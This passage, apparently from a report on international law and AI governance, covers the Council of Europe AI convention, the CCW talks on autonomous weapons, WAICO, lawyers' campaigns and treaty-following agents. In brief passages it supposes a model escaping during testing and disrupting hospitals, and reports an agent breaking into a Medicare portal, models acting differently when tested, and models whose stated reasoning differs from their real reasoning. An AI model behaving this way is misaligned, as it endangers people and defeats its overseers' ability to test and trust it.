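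Negotiators reached a different compromise on national security. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. An intelligence agency's use of AI to search phone records could therefore fall outside the convention, but in most of Europe a person under surveillance could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The convention excludes national defence altogether because the Council's founding statute of 1949 keeps defence out of all its work, not as a concession to any delegation.

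Days before the final session in March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called the draft convention a missed opportunity. The criticism is fair about the draft's treatment of companies. But the United States signed the convention, and it probably wouldn't have signed the version the EU wanted.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a meeting of justice ministers in Vilnius. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU signed it then, according to ArtDependence's *Council of Europe opens first ever Global Treaty on AI for Signature* (2024). Eunews reported that the Council's secretary general hoped ratifications would follow quickly. The Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial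 Intelligence*) lists later signatures by Canada and Japan in February 2025, Bosnia and Herzegovina that December, and Armenia and Albania in 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The database gives no date of entry into force, and its latest signature dates from June 2026.

The convention takes effect about three months after five parties ratify it, at least three of which must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The EU joined on behalf of its 27 members, which have left the signing to it, so in practice the three must come from the Council's other 19 members, such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine.

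Once the convention is in force, each party will report on its measures within two years and periodically after that to a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined. The Council of Europe requires non-members that join to help pay for this monitoring. The convention creates no court, and the parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

### How autonomous weapons became a question for the laws of war

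In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. His report that April covered robots that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He acknowledged that such machines would not kill out of panic or revenge and might sometimes spare civilians. But he doubted that anyone could be held responsible when one killed unlawfully, and he questioned whether a machine should ever decide to kill someone. He asked every state to suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons until governments had agreed on a legal framework.

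Governments took up the subject but did not take up the moratorium. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that the report led to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which is part of the UN's arms control work rather than its human rights work. The CCW dates from 1980 and has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The move narrowed the subject, because the CCW deals with conventional weapons in armed conflict, while Heyns had also worried about police forces and the right to life in general. The main question became whether a weapon can comply with the laws of war (international humanitarian law).

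Three ideas from that law shaped the talks. Distinction requires fighters to attack only military targets, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the steps attackers must take to check their target and limit civilian harm.

Suppose an army sends a drone to watch a road for six hours and destroy any vehicle that its software identifies as a tank. Distinction requires that the software not mistake a tractor for a tank, which engineers can test to some extent. Proportionality is harder because if a real tank stops beside a crowded clinic in the fifth hour, someone has to judge whether destroying it is worth the likely civilian deaths. There is no formula for this judgment, and the commander who launched the drone didn't know about the clinic.

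This is why delegates turned to human control, which the older treaties don't define. The phrase that emerged, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", helped governments agree because it left the main question open. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists questions the chair asked delegates about the phrase. One was whether a human could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and attacks a target. If so, the commander's choice of road and time might be enough, but if not, someone would have to approve the strike beside the clinic.

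### Thirty days of drafting

A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over the talks in 2017 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) describes the group's work as slow, partly because China, Russia and the United States held different views. United Nations documents record that in 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed governments that opposed a treaty to help draft a text that might turn out to be a declaration, but they also postponed the main disagreement for three years.

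The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. The December 2025 version (CCW GGE, 2025) would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Using such weapons would already be illegal, but this rule would also apply before any war begins, to factories and arms sales. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wanted to go further and ban all autonomous weapons that target people. That would be new law, because soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers.

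Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the chair's text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 did so a year later. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years.

A few governments conceded much less than the others to reach that consensus. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complains that a few delegations fundamentally changed the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. 1news.az's *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"* reports that American and Russian diplomats had removed one of them, a provision for humans to verify targets. Another United Nations transcript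 shows that Türkiye then put on record that the remaining references to human control created no new legal standard. If the text ever becomes a treaty, a lawyer could cite Türkiye's statement as evidence that the drafters did not mean to change the law.

Russia argued that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that nobody had given a convincing reason for further limits, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. This is the disadvantage of relying on the laws of war. They gave rival governments a common vocabulary, and every delegation could accept that they apply, but a government that opposes new rules can conclude that the existing ones are enough. According to In den Bosch's summary for Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, supporters of new rules reply that there are gaps in accountability because humanitarian law puts duties on states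 and individuals and not on machines.

### One night in November

The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating one within a year, and a larger group would have accepted a 2028 deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. The CCW has 128 parties, so a vote would probably have gone in favor of a binding instrument.

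The CCW adopts new protocols by consensus, without a vote. The convention provides for conferences to adopt them in the same way as the original text, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. The CCW also decides procedure by consensus, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes a 2025 annual meeting that lasted 31 minutes because delegates had agreed to a shortened format without the usual debate.

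*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports support the outline of his account. The table shows how the proposed mandate changed as the majority tried to find wording that Russia and the United States would accept.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
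|---|---|
| Thursday evening | Rival wordings in brackets: "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", a "protocol" or an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
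| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any kind of negotiations. Accounts differ on how much of the blame lies with Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, focuses on Russia. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* says that Russia, the United States, Israel and several other countries all considered a new protocol premature. Under consensus, a government that agrees with an objector does not need to object itself.

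A state also doesn't need the veto to avoid being bound by a new protocol, because each party to the CCW chooses which protocols to accept. Russia could have allowed the negotiations and then declined to join the protocol. It presumably objected because a widely accepted treaty can influence how people judge a weapon even in countries that haven't joined, and may in time help to form customary law.

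The change of verb mattered less than the night's events suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution creating a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime. The committee finished a treaty five years later. The CCW mandate is weak because it calls for an "instrument", which, unlike a convention, may not be binding, and because it requires consensus for whatever the experts produce.

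According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a treaty was still possible and called the result a "significant achievement". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which it only regulates. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, called the result "pushing the can down the road" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

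The CCW's record supports Fihn. The convention has not restricted a new type of weapon since the 1990s. The Guardian reported that it had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, but this overlooks a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

Supporters of a treaty could move the subject from the CCW to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly has already asked the CCW's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call for negotiations, according to the ICRC. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state could stop it from opening talks. Governments also negotiated the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out of both. Governments negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably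 face the same choice between stronger rules and the participation of the main military powers.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China avoided having to reach consensus by designing an organisation itself and then inviting other countries to join. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies that autumn. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries, which they do not name, signed the founding agreement at the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026, and that the organisation's provisional seat is Shanghai.

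Countries that don't like a founding agreement can stay out but can't stop the others from going ahead. China had recently used the same method to set up the International Organization for Mediation, which helps settle disputes. More than 30 countries signed its convention in Hong Kong in May 2025, and the organization opened there that October. As with most treaties, WAICO's signatories will probably still have to ratify the agreement.

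The official account describes WAICO's aims better than its powers. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the organisation will be open to all countries and will try to narrow the global AI divide. The chair's statement also asked countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models and supported the UN's central role in AI governance. The request for safeguards is addressed to governments and does not describe what WAICO may require of its members.

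The organization's powers will depend on ordinary treaty clauses that decide, for example, whether its decisions bind members or only advise them, whether each state has one vote, and whether its staff may inspect anything. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes a treaty body that could set binding safety standards, monitor compliance, settle disputes and share computing power with poorer countries. His proposal is not evidence of what the 29 countries signed.

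Huang takes one of his models from civil aviation, where a state may depart from an international standard but must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference. Under a similar rule for AI, a government that let companies release powerful models without outside testing would have to say so. Governments might accept this duty because it is modest. Huang also recommends a framework convention with later protocols, so that duties can grow as governments agree on more. He adds that military AI would need separate treaties.

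WAICO's main attraction is that its founding agreement gives developing countries a place in a body devoted to AI. The United States, whose delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI, is unlikely to join. The organisation could still matter for safety if it bound China, where many of the leading developers outside the United States are based, but its published aims give little reason to expect that soon.

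### What would happen if a model escaped?

Suppose an unreleased model escapes onto the internet while an American company is testing it, copies itself to servers in several countries and begins to interfere with hospitals. None of the three projects deals directly with this scenario, a small version of the loss of control that many scientists fear.

The Council of Europe convention comes closest. It generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, but it makes an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights. A lawyer could argue that the exception covers this test, since patients have a right to life. Even if the United States ratified the convention and accepted that argument, it would only have to address the risk from a private company, and it could choose how. If the company were building the model for the armed forces, the convention would probably not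 apply.

The convention also obliges each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is the closest any of the projects has come to a red line for civilian AI, but the convention requires only the assessment, which each government makes for itself. The parties could later adopt a protocol that adds a list of forbidden uses or a duty to contain models during tests.

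The weapons talks would not cover the escape, because the model is not a weapon and there is no armed conflict. They are still relevant in one respect, because the experts' September report required that people be able to understand an autonomous weapon's use and anticipated effects, and the ICRC wants to ban weapons whose effects are unpredictable. Developers of frontier models could face a similar requirement, but the CCW has no authority to impose one. It also does not cover military software that only recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer approves them in seconds.

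Human rights law governs how a government treats people, and the laws of war determine whether an attack is lawful. Neither was designed for an accident in a private laboratory that endangers people in many countries, so lawyers who start from either one have to extend it to cover such an accident. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a closer model, since it requires a state to warn others when a release of radioactive material could cross its borders. No government has yet opened negotiations on an equivalent for AI.

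## How do lawyers influence the debate from outside government?

Only governments can open talks on a treaty about escaped models. Lawyers in universities, associations and campaigns can publish statements of what the law already requires, press governments to negotiate, or help design AI systems that follow legal rules. It is often hard to show that this work changed a decision, because several groups usually ask for the same thing at once.

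### Statements signed by a hundred lawyers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of international lawyers formed the Oxford Process to set out how international law protects people and services from cyberattacks. Harold Koh, a member who teaches law at Yale and was legal adviser to the US State Department from 2009 to 2013, said the various groups already working on such rules were "all stalemated". More than 100 leaders in the field signed each of the Oxford group's statements, which cover areas such as health care, elections and infrastructure, according to Harvard Law School's report of a talk by Koh.

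The convenors, who include Dapo Akande of Oxford University, hold workshops with specialists, draft a short text and invite international lawyers to sign it. The method is quick because nobody needs instructions from a government, and lawyers who disagree can decline to sign without blocking the text, whereas under the consensus rule one government can stop it. However, the list of names doesn't show how many lawyers read the text and declined to sign.

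The *Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* that deals with information operations, such as disinformation aimed at another country's voters, has ten points and 111 signatories. Some of the points are close to circular. For example, states must not run such operations "when they would violate the principles of sovereignty and non-intervention", but the hard question is which operations do. A much firmer point requires states to outlaw propaganda for war. The United States entered a reservation to the treaty article on this subject because its constitution protects speech, so at least one major power had declined to accept what the signatories presented as a general duty.

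The signatories include a former judge of the International Court of Justice, a Nuremberg prosecutor and an official of Japan's foreign ministry. Most are professors in Europe and North America, with a few in countries such as Iran, India, Chile, Argentina and the Philippines. None listed an institution in China or Russia, and the only African post on the list is Richard Goldstone's former seat on South Africa's Constitutional Court. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably say that the text represents only part of the profession.

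Koh says that the United Nations has since quoted the group's work. Koh also says that governments tend to accept legal rules when someone states them firmly, but that is too strong, since several governments still call due diligence in cyberspace voluntary. Koh's more modest argument, that "you can't beat something with nothing," is better. A foreign ministry lawyer with a week to prepare a position will probably start from whatever text exists.

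The group also plans to address AI, but no statement on it seems to have appeared by December 2026. AI is harder to address with this method than cyberspace, where the lawyers could apply settled rules about what states may do to each other. The most serious risks from frontier AI come from private companies, and there is little state practice on whether a government must inspect a model before its release. A statement could usefully declare that states' existing duties cover AI laboratories, but it could not create a body to inspect them.

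### The warnings of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up. Four days later, Koh and Walton (2026) told fellow lawyers in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that such warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The paper's full title begins "September 12th's Red Alert", presumably a reference to Amodei's essay.

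The timing made sense because governments often justify inaction by saying that regulation would hurt their companies, and this is harder to argue when the companies' own leaders ask for restraint. But Amodei was appealing to the industry, and an agreement among companies raises different legal problems from an agreement among states.

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a pact between AI companies to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), who are lawyers in private practice, advise companies on reducing this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Such work attracts less attention than a public appeal, but it may have a more immediate effect, because a company's lawyers can stop a safety pact if they think it will lead to a prosecution.

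### Professional associations

The International Law Association (ILA), a private body founded in 1873, works through committees that study a subject for several years. According to the Centre for International Law's *ILA Executive Council approves new ILA Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2025), the association approved a committee on AI in May 2025, with a four-year mandate and Jon Truby of the National University of Singapore as chair. Its five subjects are global norms, human rights, accountability across borders, the law of particular sectors, and sustainable and ethical development. The committee plans to write guidelines and model instruments, which are draft texts that governments can copy.

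The committee's panel in Geneva, ITU's *From Fragmentation to Coherence*, was scheduled for 7 July 2026, the second day of the UN Global Dialogue. It had 45 minutes to discuss how the frameworks of the EU, the Council of Europe, UNESCO, national governments and standards bodies fit together. Many of the diplomats responsible for those frameworks were in the city, but most were presumably busy with the Dialogue. In August the committee had a longer session at the association's conference in Vienna, with ten minutes for each of its five sub-committees. The programme, in the Centre for International Law's *ILA Biennial Conference 2026 Vienna*, listed "ongoing work and future plans". ILA conferences can also discuss reports and proposed resolutions, but the programme included none from this committee.

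That is a normal pace for the ILA, whose influence has sometimes been large but slow. In 1966 it adopted the Helsinki Rules on sharing rivers that cross borders. Governments drew on them for a 1997 UN convention, which entered into force in 2014. An AI committee that reports in 2029 will be writing about systems that don't exist yet, so its most durable work will probably be on questions that don't depend on a particular model, such as which country's courts should hear a claim.

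The committee's members are more varied than those on the Oxford list. Both co-rapporteurs, who help prepare its reports, work in Qatar. Other members come from Argentina, Chile and South Korea, and one was legal counsel to the Organisation of African, Caribbean and Pacific States for 18 years. Zoltán Turbék, a former diplomat, contributed to the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Asha Hemrajani, who leads the sub-committee on sectors, studied electrical engineering. None of the 18 people in the Vienna programme works at a Chinese institution. In December 2025 the committee helped with a workshop on AI sovereignty before India's summit, which the International Law Association's *Governing AI for People, Planet and Progress* describes as focusing on Asia and the wider global South.

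The International Bar Association launched an AI institute on 8 June 2026. Dino (2026) reports in *International Bar Association launches AI Institute* that the institute can draw on a network of more than 80,000 lawyers and 190 bar associations and law societies, and aims to involve countries that have had little part in AI governance. The institute is too new to judge, but no other legal body in the AI debate can reach as many practising lawyers.

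### The campaign for red lines

Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its organisers are the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, and to enforce the bans.

More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) groups the best-known names by position:

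- nine former heads of state or ministers, including Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia
- ten Nobel laureates, including Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz
- AI pioneers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao
- policymakers, including a former president of the UN General Assembly
- public intellectuals, including Yuval Noah Harari and Stephen Fry
- industry figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

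Lawyers have no group of their own, though some appear under another title. Robinson, for example, was a barrister and law professor before becoming president. The lack of a separate group is understandable, since the campaign needed famous supporters more than drafters. Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, brought direct experience of a working prohibition.

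The campaign cites past agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents, but a treaty lawyer might have questioned these examples. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and the UN's talks on cloning ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration. These agreements show that governments can condemn something together, but they are poor models for the enforceable rules the campaign wants.

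With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not opened negotiations on such an agreement, and the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. The closest they came was a joint statement that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, and for UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, help with verification and convene governments once AI reached certain levels of capability. They didn't define those levels or prohibit anything. By late October more than 30 leaders had joined, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can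 Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

António Guterres's proposed one-year deadline for a global AI framework runs to November 2027. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him as asking for something "principles-based", and principles are usually much looser than prohibitions. In October, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr urged middle-sized powers to establish red lines as they prepared for the June 2027 Geneva summit, according to PYMNTS's summary of their commentary.

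The campaign may have had more success in spreading its vocabulary. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But Chinese and Western scientists had already used the phrase in a joint statement in Beijing in March 2024, so it is impossible to say how much of Türk's wording came from the campaign.

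Lee Jae-min, a law professor at Seoul National University, expects that a comprehensive agreement could take years and recommends starting with something smaller. *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (Lee, 2026) suggests that emergency safeguards may be the minimum that governments can accept for now. On 24 September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI accidents. A hotline wouldn't ban anything, but it could stop one government from mistaking the other's escaped model for a deliberate attack, and the two governments don't first have to agree on what AI should be allowed to do.

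### Scholars in China and the global South

Legal scholars in China often try to influence legislation by publishing complete draft laws. In 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model AI law that would require companies to get a permit for products on a "negative list". In March 2024 Zhang Linghan, then a member of the UN Advisory Body, and other academics published their own proposal. Neither text was official, but ministries can borrow wording from such drafts. This approach does not depend on public pressure, which the red lines campaign relies on and which is much harder to apply in China.

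In Latin America, one question has been whether a general law of AI is already emerging. A column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*, argues that it is only partly true that AI exists in a legal vacuum. It says the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe convention, the OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation increasingly cover the same subjects in different language, and asks whether customary law is forming. The idea appeals to countries that had little part in negotiating these texts, because custom can protect states that never signed anything. However, custom requires states to believe that the law obliges them to act, and governments chose voluntary principles largely to avoid an obligation. The column is more persuasive on precaution. It cites the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific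 certainty should not be a reason for postponing effective measures.

Others start from human rights. Yuval Shany, an Israeli professor of international law, has proposed an international AI bill of human rights, which he presented at the University of Tokyo in January 2026 (Accelerator Fellowship Programme, *Professor Yuval Shany extends global dialogue on an International AI bill*, 2026). Most states have already joined the main human rights treaties, so their governments would be extending existing promises rather than accepting an unfamiliar idea of "AI safety" from richer countries.

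### Building law into AI systems

Other lawyers work on AI systems themselves. The Institute for Law & AI, which began as the Legal Priorities Project, does conventional policy research, including work on the design of a German AI safety institute. Its researchers have also helped develop legal alignment, the study of how to design AI systems that operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Legal alignment changes how the system behaves, rather than putting duties on the people who make or use it, as regulation does.

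Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey the field. The 17 authors include lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers, and they distinguish three uses of law:

- **Rules to obey.** An AI system building a website would respect copyright as a human developer must, even though the law doesn't treat the system as a person who can break it.
- **Methods of interpretation.** Suppose a system has instructions to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to identify the owner of an anonymous account. It would consider similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction, much as a judge interprets a vague statute.
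- **Structures to copy.** A system that handles someone's money would follow principles from the law on agents and trustees, which means staying within its authority, avoiding conflicts of interest and asking when instructions are unclear.

The main argument for this approach is legitimacy. Companies now write most of the principles their models follow. But laws in a democracy come from a public process, and courts have tested many of them in real disputes. Law also has established ways to handle conflicts between principles, which a short company document may lack.

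The paper calls legal alignment a "lower bound" because plenty of harmful conduct is legal, and says it can't replace regulation or excuse a developer from liability. Too much obedience can also be harmful, for example if a self-driving car never exceeds the speed limit, even when a passenger urgently needs a hospital.

Unjust laws are the hardest case. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system must not carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and suggest international human rights law as a possible guide when national law violates rights. But someone has to decide which laws the system may disregard, and if the developer decides, the approach loses much of the public legitimacy that justified it. Kolt and colleagues themselves warn that systems that choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law.

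The practical results so far are uneven. Frontier AI laws in California and New York refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, which resembles the idea of judging a system by human law. OpenAI's published specification tells its models to comply with applicable laws. The first constitution for Anthropic's Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the revised version does not. Kolt and colleagues conclude that developers don't generally design current systems to comply with the law.

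### Agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to agreements between states. A government would configure its AI agents to follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. The proposal is meant to help with a problem in any AI treaty, which is that a state may not trust a rival's promises and may not want inspectors looking closely at its own systems. It also deals with agents that break a treaty for their government's benefit without being ordered to, since other states would probably assume the government had ordered the breach.

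Before acting, the agent would go through these steps:

1. It checks whether its goal, or any step it plans to take, might raise a problem under the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works through the plausible interpretations.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty has set up, and ranks the interpretations.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with the "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty or that body may define.
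5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another way to proceed. Otherwise it continues.

A treaty might forbid cyberattacks on power grids without making clear whether searching for weak points counts as an attack. If a ministry told its AI agent to search a rival's grid, and the agent put the chance of breaching the treaty at 30% when the limit was 5%, the agent would refuse.

The limit is hard to set because small risks add up across many actions. Suppose the ministry's agents take 100 independent actions, each with a 5% chance of being a breach. The chance of no breach is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so at least one breach is almost certain even though every agent followed the rule. A careful drafter would limit the total risk across all of a state's agents, just as a computing threshold should count every training run behind a model.

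Skill in legal reasoning is probably not the main obstacle. Researchers entered anonymous AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary case between states. The submissions received average to superior scores, and some were nearly perfect. Judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation, but models have been improving quickly.

The main difficulty is that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. The law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, a signatory of the Oxford statement, asked models to identify rules of customary international law. The models described the correct method, but further questioning showed that they had searched the literature generally and relied on inappropriate sources such as reports by non-profits. A government reading an agent's explanation could therefore be reassured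 by reasoning that the agent never used.

One reply is that nobody can read a human judge's mind either, and that states could test the agents until they were satisfied with the decisions, whatever the reasoning behind them. This would work if a system behaved the same way in use as in testing, but some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. A government could also replace the approved agent after testing, so each state would still have to check what its rival was running. Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint between the United States and China depends on this kind of checking, but software is easier to swap than a data centre is to hide.

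The proposal also covers only agents that governments deploy, so it would not have covered OpenAI's agent, which broke into the Medicare portal during a private company's test.

### Bringing in practising lawyers

Most of this work comes from academics and specialist researchers. Some practising lawyers want more of their colleagues to take part. They argue that AI safety lacks political will more than research, and that lawyers know how to build support among legislators, judges and journalists. Litigators are also trained to find weaknesses in evidence, which could be useful when a company publishes a safety test of its own model. A court would want to know who ran the test, what the testers left out and whether anyone opposed to the conclusion had been able to examine the test.

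One suggestion is to apply legal standards of proof to these tests. In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim usually needs only to be more likely true than not. A regulator could require stronger evidence before accepting that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon than before accepting that it rarely gives bad tax advice. Developers would then have to say how confident they are, and lawyers have long experience of arguing about such thresholds.

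Another suggestion, cross-examining models as if they were witnesses, seems less promising. A barrister exposes a lying witness partly by finding contradictions, but a model may contradict itself just because the question was worded differently. The technique might still be useful for finding faults if researchers who understand the model interpret the answers.

It is also doubtful that many lawyers will join the debate. Newcomers face an enormous amount of material and have trouble telling which work is important. Some lawyers have stopped following AI news because so much of it is advertising for new legal software. An advocate's habit of arguing for one side can also be a disadvantage in a field where the facts are unsettled.

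Lawyers who don't want to change careers can help in narrower ways. Courts will need expert witnesses as cases about AI accidents arrive, and a solicitor who has never met an AI safety researcher won't know whom to call. A list of researchers willing to testify would take little effort to compile, and it would help get their evidence before judges, who can issue orders.

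## Do treaties work, and do they come in time?

Much of the legal work on AI aims at a treaty, so its value depends partly on whether treaties change what governments do. Lawyers usually answer with examples. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) used statistics instead and reached the conclusion in its title. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, is himself an international lawyer.

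### What 224 studies found

The method comes from medicine, where researchers combine many trials of a drug into one overall estimate. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes a ten-year project whose team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Only 82 had enough detail to combine, yielding 199 estimates for 53 treaties on trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

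Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. In the other five fields, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies linking it to poorer human rights practices, more child labour and no gains in health. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. Oddly, studies linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a 1947 trade treaty, to less child labour.

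The team also compared four treaty features. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Mathieu Poirier, an epidemiologist who worked on the study, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement means a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific consequence. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these other fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without such mechanisms. The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on reports and regular meetings, so it would not meet that standard.

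Enforcing an AI treaty would be unusually hard. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the agencies that monitor the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties can only report violations to the UN Security Council, which deadlocked over Syria's use of chemical weapons. The United States and China both have vetoes on the Council, so an AI treaty that relied on it could not punish either of the two leading AI powers.

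### Problems with the method

The 82 studies measured very different things, so Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). A Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, but not how large it is. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut deaths by 30%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. Its Z-statistic is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, below the 2 or so that researchers usually want before they call a result significant. If another study finds that a different treaty cut deaths by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, its Z-statistic is 4. By this measure the second treaty looks far more successful, although its estimated effect is thirty times smaller. "No significant effect" can therefore mean that a treaty did nothing or that researchers had too little data, and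 Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge both possibilities.

It is also hard to know what a country would have done without the treaty, because governments choose whether to join. If only governments that already planned to comply join a treaty, it will look effective even if it changed nothing. If repressive governments join to improve their image, a useful treaty can look harmful. The political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein had a long argument about this problem over a rule of the International Monetary Fund. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), which defends Simmons's position, argues that a treaty can both attract the countries most likely to comply and constrain them once they join. Finance is one of the fields in which treaties seem to work, so even the evidence of success is open to question. The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, since governments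 probably accept sanctions more readily when they don't expect to face them.

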